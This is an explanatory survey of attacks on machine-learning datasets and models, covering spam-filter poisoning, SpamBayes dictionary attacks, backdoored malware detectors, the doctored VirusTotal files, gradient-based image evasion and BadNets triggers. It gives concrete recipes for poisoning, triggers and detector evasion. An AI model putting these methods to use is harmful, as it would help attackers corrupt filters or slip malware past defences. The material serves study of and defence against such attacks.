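# Attacks on the datasets used to train and test machine learning systems

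## How poisoning, evasion and extraction work

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns what spam looks like from emails that people have sorted, and a language model learns grammar, facts and style from text that its developers gathered, much of it from the web. Outsiders can exploit this in three ways. In poisoning, they add or change training data so that the model behaves as they want. In evasion, they change an input to the finished model, rather than its training data, so that the model produces a wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. In extraction, they recover training data from the model.

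The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past the linear filters of the day. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts more than 11,354 papers in the field on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

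### What a model learns from, and who can touch it

A crude spam filter might count the phrases typical of spam in each email and use that one number to classify the email as "spam" or "legitimate". The correct answer for an email is its label, and the labelled emails used to train the filter are the training set. Training adjusts a few numbers inside the filter, called parameters, so that it fits the training set as closely as possible. The loss measures how bad the fit is, so worse answers give a higher loss. Because a filter could fit the training set well by memorising the labels, developers then measure it on a test set of labelled emails that were not used in training.

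Outsiders can reach this process at six points.

| Stage | What the developers do | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gather examples from users or the web | Post material for a crawler to find, or submit examples directly |
| Labelling | Attach the right answers, by hand or by software | Give wrong answers as a rater, or submit material that the software mislabels |
| Storage | Keep the data, or a list of links to it | Alter the stored copy or the content behind a link |
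| Training | Fit the parameters | Tamper with the code, or with the whole process if the developers have hired it out |
| Testing | Measure the model on unseen examples | Leak test questions into training data, or alter the test |
| Use | Let the model answer live inputs | Send crafted inputs and queries |

Machine learning differs most from ordinary computer security in how it collects data. Ordinary security tries to keep strangers out, but dataset builders often invite them to contribute data, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out. The paper distinguishes passive manipulation, in which someone leaves corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, from active manipulation, in which someone sends corrupted samples directly to a system that collects them, such as a spam filter or a chatbot.

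### Poisoning: choosing data with the training in mind

A poisoner has to think one step ahead. The planted data does nothing by itself; it matters only through the model that somebody later fits to it. Biggio and Roli therefore write poisoning as a problem with two levels, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; A(w^{\star}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\star} \in \arg\min_{w} \, L(D \cup D_p,\, w)$$

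The right-hand side describes how the developer trains the model, choosing the parameters $w$ that minimize the training loss $L$ on the clean data $D$ and the planted data $D_p$ together. The resulting parameters are $w^{\star}$. On the left-hand side, the attacker chooses $D_p$ from $\Phi$, the set of all plants the attacker could manage, so that the trained model scores as high as possible on $A$, the attacker's measure of success. $A$ might be the number of errors on ordinary email, or the filter's confidence that one particular scam is legitimate.

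The crude filter illustrates the two levels. Suppose it stores the average number of suspicious phrases per email in each class and assigns a new email to the class with the nearer average. (An average is the solution to a fitting problem, because it minimises the sum of squared distances to the points in its class.) Three legitimate emails contain 1, 2 and 3 suspicious phrases, and three spam emails contain 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 5, and the filter classifies all six emails correctly.

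Now the attacker adds one email to the training set, with 22 suspicious phrases and the label "legitimate". The legitimate average rises to (1 + 2 + 3 + 22) / 4 = 7, and the boundary moves to 7.5, so the spam email with 7 phrases reaches the inbox. The filter still classifies the other five emails correctly, so a developer who glances at the overall accuracy might notice little wrong. If the planted email has 30 phrases instead of 22, the legitimate average rises to 9 and overtakes the spam average. The boundary moves to 8.5 and its sides swap, so the filter gets four of the six emails wrong, rejecting all three legitimate ones and letting through the spam email with 9 phrases.

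How far this goes depends on the amount of clean data. If $n$ clean points have average $\mu$, then $k$ planted points at position $z$ shift the average by

$$\frac{k\,(z - \mu)}{n + k}$$

With 3,000 legitimate emails instead of three, a single plant at 22 moves the average by less than 0.01, and the attacker needs 1,000 plants to repeat the original shift of 5. The attack on this classifier therefore depends on the poisoning rate (the share of the training data that is poisoned) rather than the poison count (the number of poisoned examples). This may not be true of other kinds of model. A simple check on the data also makes the attack harder. If the developer of the six-email filter discards any email with more than 10 phrases, one plant no longer causes any error, and the attacker needs four to get the 7-phrase email through.

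Experiments on real learning methods match the toy example. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examined a detector that keeps a running average of normal data and flags whatever lies far from it. An attacker with full control over the incoming data could move the average in a chosen direction, by a distance that grew linearly with the number of planted points. A larger working set slowed this movement. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) found that a single optimised point significantly shifted the boundary of a linear classifier. That point also lay far from the genuine members of its class, so a search for outliers could find it.

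Planning a poisoning attack on a larger model takes a lot of computation because, in principle, the attacker must retrain the model to see the effect of each candidate planted example. For simple classifiers, the attacker can instead replace the training problem with the mathematical conditions that hold at its solution, then improve the planted examples step by step. Biggio and Roli judged this impractical for deep networks, and much of the later work consists of approximations that need less computation.

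### Evasion: moving the input instead of the boundary

A spammer who cannot write to the training set can still get the 7-phrase email through the clean filter, by deleting three of the phrases. The email now scores 4, below the boundary at 5. In general form:

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell\big(f_w(x'),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the changed input. The trained model's output is $f_w(x')$, $\ell$ is the loss on that single output, $d$ measures distance, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows. The parameters $w$ stay fixed throughout.

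The definition of a small change depends on the material. For a photograph, it may be a shift in pixel values too faint to see. A malicious program must still work after the change, and a scam message must still contain its offer. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker will use the largest change allowed, $\varepsilon$, to make the model confidently wrong. They therefore reject the common belief that adversarial examples should be as close to the original as possible, and say that a security test should raise this limit gradually and record how fast accuracy falls.

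### Extraction: getting the data back out

Extraction runs in the opposite direction, from the model to the data. The attacker looks for a query whose output reproduces a training example:

$$\text{find } q \text{ such that } d\big(f_w(q),\, z\big) \le \varepsilon \text{ for some } z \in D$$

Here $q$ is the query, $f_w(q)$ is the output, and $z$ is an example from the training set $D$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output is an exact copy of $z$. Extraction is possible because a model can memorize particular training examples, storing them in a way that lets someone recover them.

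The attacker does not have $D$, though, so they cannot directly check whether the condition is true. A fluent output may be a training document or text the model made up. Membership inference, deciding whether a given example was in the training data, helps to tell them apart. One of the most efficient methods that Vassilev and colleagues describe uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on examples in the training set, so an example with an unusually low loss was probably among them.

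Even the crude filter can reveal its training data. Someone who knows that the poisoned legitimate average is 7, that it covers four emails and that three of them contain 1, 2 and 3 phrases can work out that the fourth contains 4 × 7 − 6 = 22. Knowing everything except the missing record is a strong assumption, but researchers have made the same assumption when reconstructing training examples from neural networks. Model extraction is a separate attack that copies the model's parameters or behaviour.

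### What the attacker is after

Attackers with the same access to data can have different goals. The least specific is general damage, where the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible and $A$ in the poisoning formula is the loss on clean data. Such attacks tend to be easy to notice because they lower the model's ordinary accuracy. They may also be hard to carry out against modern systems. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 papers in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and found that the stealthy versions against deep networks required the attacker to alter a large part of the training set. They considered it unclear whether these attacks would work in practice.

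A targeted error is harder to detect. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen wrong answer on one or a few inputs and to work as before on everything else. A test set of several thousand examples is unlikely to contain the targeted inputs.

A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a patch of pixels, or a pair of sunglasses in a face-recognition system. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) gives the recipe for images in compact form. The attacker picks a share $\rho$ of the training examples at random and replaces each of them:

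$$(x_i,\, y_i) \;\mapsto\; (x_i + \eta(x_i),\; t)$$

The attacker adds the trigger pattern $\eta$ to the image $x_i$ and replaces the true label $y_i$ with the target class $t$. The model learns to associate the pattern with that class. It performs normally on clean images, so an ordinary test does not reveal the backdoor, but it tends to classify any image with the trigger as $t$. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended. The attacker needs access first to the training data and later to the input that carries the trigger.

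Extraction and membership inference attacks aim to reveal confidential information, and they usually require only query access to the model. Poisoning can also help reveal such information. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy, but Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which planted data made it easier to infer sensitive properties of a training set.

Many poisoners do not control the labels, because somebody else assigns or checks them. The backdoor recipe above pairs images with false labels, which a careful human would notice. In clean-label poisoning, every planted example carries a label that a human checker would accept. The 22-phrase email, for example, could be a genuine newsletter about how to recognise scams, which would make the label "legitimate" true. For image classifiers, Goldblum and colleagues describe a method called feature collision. To have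 a particular photograph of a cat classified as a dog, the attacker slightly alters the pixels of dog photographs until the network's internal representation of each is close to that of the cat. A checker still sees dogs labelled "dog", but after training, the network classifies images with representations in that region as dogs, including the cat. The method works best when the victim reuses a ready-made network and trains only its last layer, and it is unreliable when the attacker does not know which network that is. *SAGE* (2026) observes that such examples survive inspections that would immediately expose a false label.

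### Threat models

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, a list of assumptions about what the attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they have.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the data, the model and the training method, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the outputs. Between the two, an attacker may train a substitute model on similar data, design the attack against it, and hope the attack also works on the target. Biggio and Roli add that attackers always know something about the target. For example, anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

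Access describes which of the six stages the attacker can reach and whether that includes the labels. Budget is how many examples the attacker may change and by how much. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), poisoning differs from noise partly in its budget. A poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt within a fixed budget, whereas under noise, chance decides which examples an adversary can corrupt.

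Published work makes very different assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. The attacker in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) sees the parameters at every step of training and, in the more general version, can replace training points. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) posts material online without knowing which pages a crawler will visit or which of them will survive filtering, and can test the material beforehand only with publicly released filtering tools. A result that assumes the first kind of attacker sets an upper limit on the damage, but it is little evidence of how likely anyone is to reach that limit.

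### Four questions to put to a dataset

Only a few employees can write to some datasets, but anyone with a web page or an email account can write to others.

Biggio and Roli argue that poisoned data must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, so a search for outliers should find it. That is true of the 22-phrase email. Their argument is less reassuring for backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

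Cinà and colleagues class poisoned data as a small amount if it makes up no more than 10% of the training set. Ten percent might be a few hundred emails for one user's spam filter, but it is 100 million documents in a collection of a billion.

Once developers have downloaded a bad copy of a public dataset, no one can recall it. They often work from a snapshot, a fixed copy of changing content taken at one time, and correcting the source changes neither the snapshots already on their disks nor the models already trained on them. By contrast, Microsoft could switch off Tay, a Twitter chatbot that turned racist after users fed it abuse, and according to Biggio and Roli it took the company 16 hours to do so.

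## Spam and malware collections: data partly written by the attacker

Spammers write a large part of every spam filter's training set. Antivirus companies similarly have to train their detectors on malware (viruses, ransomware and other harmful programs) made by the people they want to stop. These attackers can reach the training data without breaking into anything, just by continuing to send spam and release malware, and they earn money when a filter fails.

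Much of the early contest between spammers and filter developers was over evasion. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 spammers began to put the message inside an image, where a text filter could not read it. Developers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise, much as websites distort text to keep out bots.

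### Beating one person's filter

In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tested whether added words could get spam past it. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random words added, according to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). Only 0.04% of the messages got through. He used those messages to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually learned which words POPFile treated as signs of legitimate mail. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam message into his inbox. The attack was evasion rather than poisoning, and the evil filter served as a substitute model.

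The winning words were specific to him, so a spammer would have to repeat the search for each recipient, which would take 10 billion messages for a million addresses. The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and a contributor to a 2004 online discussion, *spam classification breaker*, guessed that he had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott there. The same contributor described an easier trick, which he had seen only rarely, in which the spammer replies to something the victim posted on a public mailing list and includes the victim's own text.

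Graham-Cumming's attack also needs feedback. A spammer can get it from a remote image, which the recipient's mail program fetches from the spammer's server when the message is opened. Atwood notes in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that Outlook Express began to block such images from unknown senders with Windows XP Service Pack 2.

### Making a filter reject legitimate mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the training data of SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They wanted the filter to reject legitimate mail, because a user who keeps losing real messages will switch it off and see all the spam. They assumed that the attacker can send emails on which the victim later trains the filter, can write the body of those emails but not the headers, and cannot choose the label. Every attack email enters the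 training set correctly labeled as spam.

SpamBayes splits emails into tokens, mostly words, and gives each token $w$ a score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain $w$. A token that occurs only in spam scores 1, and a token that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0. Because a rare token gives little evidence, the filter pulls its score towards a default value $x$:

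$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training emails that contain the token, and $s$ sets the strength of the pull. To judge a new email $E$, the filter takes up to 150 tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

$$I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}, \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \log f(w)\Big)$$

Here $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of tokens used. $S(E)$ has the same form as $H(E)$, with $1 - f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. $H$ approaches 1 when the tokens look like spam, and $S$ approaches 1 when they look legitimate. By default, SpamBayes accepts an email that scores up to 0.15, classifies anything above 0.9 as spam, and marks the rest "unsure".

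Under these formulas, adding one word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of an email that contains it. The attacker therefore does best to include every word that the victim's legitimate mail might contain. Nelson and colleagues call the practical version a dictionary attack.

An invented example shows why a few emails can be enough. Suppose a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "quarterly" occurs in 5 of the spam emails and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's score, ignoring the default value, is 0.09. After the victim trains on 101 attack emails that contain the word, the score is 0.68. A common word that occurs in 100 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails also starts at 0.09, but rises only to 0.16. The attack works mainly by raising the scores of uncommon words, because 101 emails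 outnumber the few that already contain them.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails that combines mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these emails, half of them spam. One version of the attack email contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet version worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails, 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

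The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 2%, the Usenet emails held 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set, so the attacker had written more than 85% of the tokens. A limit on message size might have stopped these emails, but Nelson and colleagues set such checks aside, arguing that an attacker could adapt to them.

Nelson and colleagues' focused attack needs fewer words, because it aims to block one particular email. For example, a contractor could try to block a rival's bid by sending the client spam that contains the names of the rival, its products and its employees. In tests on a 5,000-message inbox with 20 target emails, an attacker who could guess only 30% of a target's tokens used 300 attack emails to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. (Nelson and colleagues give 300 as 16% of the original training emails,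 but it is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack emails and half of the tokens guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

### False reports to Gmail

A large mail provider also learns from messages its users mark as "spam" or "not spam", so spammers can supply labels as well as text. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences, says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter. It counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 but does not say whether any of them worked, so they are evidence only that spammers try poisoning.

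Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. He also advises running each new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed, hand-picked set of attacks and normal messages. In his discussion of evasion, he acknowledges that limits on each account encourage attackers to buy more accounts, which black markets sell.

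### A changed program must still run

A spammer can add almost any word to an email, but a malware author has less freedom because the altered program must still run and do its harm. The detector usually works from a list of features extracted from the file, such as the permissions an Android app requests. Calculating which feature values would fool the detector is fairly easy, but building a working program with those values is much harder. People attacking image classifiers barely face this problem, since they can alter each pixel directly.

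*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on a real attack. The attacker's changes must be ones that software can make automatically. They must also preserve the program's behaviour, produce a result that looks plausible to a human analyst, and survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of unused code. Changes also have side effects. Code copied from another app to add one feature will bring others with it, some of which may look malicious.

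They then built an attack on DREBIN, a linear classifier for Android apps. Their software found the features DREBIN associated most strongly with harmless apps and extracted working pieces of code with those features from real harmless apps. It inserted these pieces into malware until DREBIN classified the malware as harmless. Each piece was placed behind a condition that is always false, so the new code never runs and the malware behaves as before. The condition is hard to resolve by static analysis, which examines a program without running it, so a cleaning tool cannot easily tell that the code is unused.

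On a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the attack succeeded for every detected malicious app that the software managed to modify, excluding those on which the code-analysis tool crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. The result assumes that the attacker knows the classifier completely, and the test of the modified apps checked only that they installed and started. Biggio and Roli note that code that never runs cannot affect a detector that watches what programs do, so the attack would not work on that kind of detector.

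A hardened version of DREBIN, Sec-SVM, did no better. It relies on more features so that an attacker has to change more of them, but this adds little difficulty when one piece of code can add many features at once. The hardening also reduced detection before any attack. Sec-SVM caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, while the ordinary classifier caught 5,330.

Developers often try to harden a detector by retraining it on examples of attacks. Berger (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found that this did little or nothing against modified Android apps when the training examples were only altered lists of features. Retraining on real modified apps was more promising, and sometimes also protected against other methods of modification.

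### Backdoors in malware detectors

The need to keep a file working also limits poisoning, though here the attacker can choose which files to use. Antivirus companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and they get many from platforms where anyone can submit files. These platforms label each file by running it through a pool of antivirus engines. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker could exploit this with clean-label poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them, and the engines correctly label them harmless. A company trains its detector on these files, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. The attacker then releases malware containing the same trigger.

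The trigger is a combination of feature values, such as a certain file size together with a certain number of sections. Severi and colleagues chose it using SHAP, which estimates how far each feature pushes a classifier towards one answer or the other. One of their strategies picks influential features and gives them values that provide the classifier with little evidence either way. A stealthier strategy copies a combination of values that occurs in real harmless files.

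They tested the attack on three public collections: EMBER (Windows programs, with 600,000 labelled training files), Contagio (10,000 PDF files) and Drebin (about 129,000 Android apps, published with the classifier of the same name). The success rates below are the share of previously detected malware that the poisoned classifier accepted once the malware carried the trigger.

| Collection | Classifier | What the attacker could change | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
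|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Decision trees | Any features; trigger uses 8 | 1% | Over 97% |
| EMBER | Neural network | Any features; trigger uses 128 | 1% | 99% |
| EMBER | Decision trees | 17 features that leave files working; attacker can only query the model | 1% | 55% |
| Contagio | Decision trees | 30 features that an editing tool can change | 1.5% | 79% |
| Drebin | Linear | 30 features, additions only | 2% | 57% |

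One percent of EMBER's training set is 6,000 files. An attacker free to choose any features could get more than half of the triggered malware past the decision trees with 1,500 poisoned files. In the tests on those trees, accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

The drop from 97% to 55% comes largely from the need to keep the files working. EMBER describes each program by 2,351 features, but most are scrambled summaries that an attacker cannot set to a chosen value by editing the file. Severi and colleagues could edit 35 directly, and removing those that conflicted with one another left 17. They inserted triggers into 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran them in an isolated environment. All the harmless programs that could hold the trigger kept their label, but only 61–66% of the malicious ones still did their harm. Insertion failed most often because the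 file was already larger than the size the trigger required. They estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless files and 47% of the malware in circulation. An attacker who writes new malware could design it to fit the trigger from the start.

A much weaker attacker had a fifth of the training data and a substitute model. Using the stealthier strategy, this attacker reduced detection of triggered malware by about 11% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and by about 40% at a rate of 4% (24,000 files).

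These results are for research classifiers. DREBIN dates from 2014 and EMBER from 2018, and both rely on static analysis alone. Commercial products often use such a classifier first and then run other checks, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often malware would get past a product in use today.

### Doctored files in shared antivirus databases

Severi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot control the labels, but an incident from 2010 suggests that labels were easier to influence than this implies. Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based security company, suspected rivals of copying its verdicts, so it created harmless files and declared them malicious on VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines. Reuters reported that there were 10 files and that as many as 14 companies declared them dangerous within a week and a half. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that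 there were 20 files and that it published the experiment to draw attention to the problem.

Copied verdicts can also affect research data. Pierazzi and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four engines on VirusTotal flagged it, so 14 copied verdicts would have been more than enough, whereas the threshold for EMBER was 40.

In August 2015, Menn reported in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (2015) that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of going much further. They said the company had secretly tried for more than ten years to make rival products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, flag harmless files as malicious. In the method they described, engineers inserted malicious code into a common piece of PC software and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival engines flagged the doctored file and, if it was similar enough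 to the original, flagged the original as well. Customers could then lose important files.

Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. When Reuters asked two weeks later about emails it had obtained, Kaspersky Lab replied that they might not be genuine and repeated its denial.

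The evidence that someone doctored files is much stronger than the evidence about who did it. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's malware research, told Reuters that many customers complained in March 2013 after Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined printer software. He took about six hours to trace the problem to a copy of the legitimate file with bad code added. Over the following months, his team found thousands of harmless files that someone had altered in this way. Avast found doctored network drivers, and AVG's former chief technology officer said bad samples came in waves, usually four a year, for about four years. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and none of the affected companies identified the culprit.

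### What it costs to reject bad data

One defence is to test each example before learning from it. In the version that Nelson and colleagues built for SpamBayes, the filter trains on 20 randomly chosen emails, trains again with the new email added, and compares the errors on 50 others. It repeats this five times and rejects the new email if adding it increases the errors too much. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary-attack email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. It failed against the focused attack, because that attack targets an email that has not arrived yet. Repeated training takes little computation with 20 emails, but would take far more for a detector that needs millions of files.

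They also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to the data, so an attack that raised all scores would do less harm. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

For malware, Severi and colleagues tried to find the planted files by looking for unusual ones. Against one of the more aggressive triggers, an outlier detector removed all 6,000 planted files and cut the attack's success rate from 44% to below 1%. It also removed 11,480 harmless files, about 4% of the harmless training data. A clustering method did worse, removing 3,372 planted files and nearly a third of the harmless ones. The outlier detector worked only when restricted to the 32 most important features; on the full set of features, it found about 1% of the planted files.

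It found 204 of the 6,000 when the attacker used the stealthier trigger. But that trigger was also less effective and had let through only 17% of the malware.

Developers can also build classifiers in which added features can only make a file look more suspicious, so attackers can't hide malware by adding harmless code to it. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a test on Windows malware in which this approach reduced the detection rate by 13% on average and caused many false alarms. They suspect that an attacker might evade such a classifier by inserting a small malicious part into a harmless app instead.

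The antivirus companies responded to the doctored files mainly by trusting one another less. AVG's bad samples stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection engine. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted a competitor's verdict without question and were spending more on checks. The companies had begun sharing samples and verdicts to identify new malware faster, and checking each verdict loses some of that speed.

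## Benchmark images: digits, objects and traffic signs

Someone who alters a photograph, unlike a malware author, can make almost any small change and still have a valid picture in which people see the same thing. This makes images convenient for research on attacks, and many studies use the same few public collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, including frogs, ships and airplanes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in 100 classes. ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Traffic-sign collections are smaller, but misreading a sign could be dangerous, since a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign may drive through a junction without stopping.

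These collections are finished, so few people could plant an image in them now. In poisoning experiments, they stand in for the pictures that developers gather from the web, including those in collections published as lists of links. Extracting the images from a trained model matters little here because anyone can download them, but extraction would matter for a model trained on private photographs of faces.

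Images also suit the mathematics of these attacks because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker, whereas an email either contains a word or does not. A researcher who has the model can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, note that early attacks relied on both smoothly varying inputs and unrestricted access to the model, and call these assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

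### Evasion by following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x),\, y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x\,\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $\varepsilon$ is again the largest change the attacker allows.

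Suppose a classifier takes three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and computes the score $x_1 - 2x_2 + 2x_3$. It labels the picture a stop sign if the score is positive. A picture of a stop sign with pixels (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.1, so the classifier labels it correctly. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. Changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ = 0.03, or about 8 levels on a 0–255 scale, gives (0.47, 0.43, 0.17). The score drops to −0.05, and the classifier no longer labels the picture a stop sign.

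Each change is small, but they all push the score the same way. The total shift is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, or 0.03 × (1 + 2 + 2) = 0.15. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so even if the weights averaged 0.1 in size, the same $\varepsilon$ would shift the score by about 9. Researchers disagree about how well this explains why small changes fool deep networks. A rival explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but people cannot perceive.

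In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one large step may go astray. The repeated form takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x^{(t)}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Clipping keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In the three-pixel example, three steps of 0.01 take the score from 0.1 to 0.05, then 0, then −0.05. A fourth step would change each pixel by a total of 0.04, so clipping reduces the change to 0.03. Projected gradient descent, the best-known version, starts from a random point within the allowed range.

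Ordinary image classifiers have almost no resistance to small adversarial changes in their input. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) trained an ImageNet classifier that classified 70% of its test images correctly. Four gradient-based attacks, which could change each pixel by at most 2 to 16 brightness levels, reduced its accuracy to between 0 and 3.1%.

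Attackers who do not have a model's parameters can estimate the gradient from the confidence scores it returns, or search using only its final answers. Both methods take many queries.

A physical attacker cannot set every pixel, because the camera's angle and distance vary, but can put something on the object itself. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack by Evtimov and colleagues, who made patterned stickers that caused an honestly trained network to misclassify a stop sign. The attacker has to find a pattern that fools the unmodified network, and that pattern may look odd on a road sign.

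### Defences against evasion

Many early defences worked only by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows about such a defence can easily get around it. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the simplest method that measurably helps is still adversarial training, or training the model on examples of attacks, as with the malware detectors.

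RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a set of strong attacks has altered them. *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, contains what appears to be a copy of its CIFAR-10 ranking. The top model, from 2023, reached a robust accuracy of 71.07%, against 93.27% on unaltered images, despite a decade of work on defences and the addition of 50 million synthetic images to its training data. The copy is undated but includes a result from 2024, so newer models may have passed this figure.

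How much this matters for a working product is less clear. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing AI security, either change the model or filter its inputs. They argue that researchers have treated the model as if it stood alone. In a real system the attacker must first get access to the model, and the queries needed to plan an attack look very different from normal use, so the operator has a chance to notice and block them. This argument is weaker for a traffic-sign reader in a car that the attacker can buy and take apart.

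### BadNets: a patch and a false label

Gu and colleagues studied a scenario in which a customer pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a ready-made one. The customer specifies the network's structure, receives the parameters, and checks the accuracy on images the trainer has never seen. The trainer wants the network to pass this check and still contain a backdoor.

BadNets first tested its attack on MNIST, using as the trigger a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. The researchers copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger and a false label to the copies, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. They tested all 90 ways of having one digit misclassified as another. The single-pixel backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger, and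 the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the network was trained to classify every digit with the trigger as the next one up. It did so more than 99% of the time, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained only on clean images.

The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 images of American stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues digitally added a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each roughly the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of the sign. They labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

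| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

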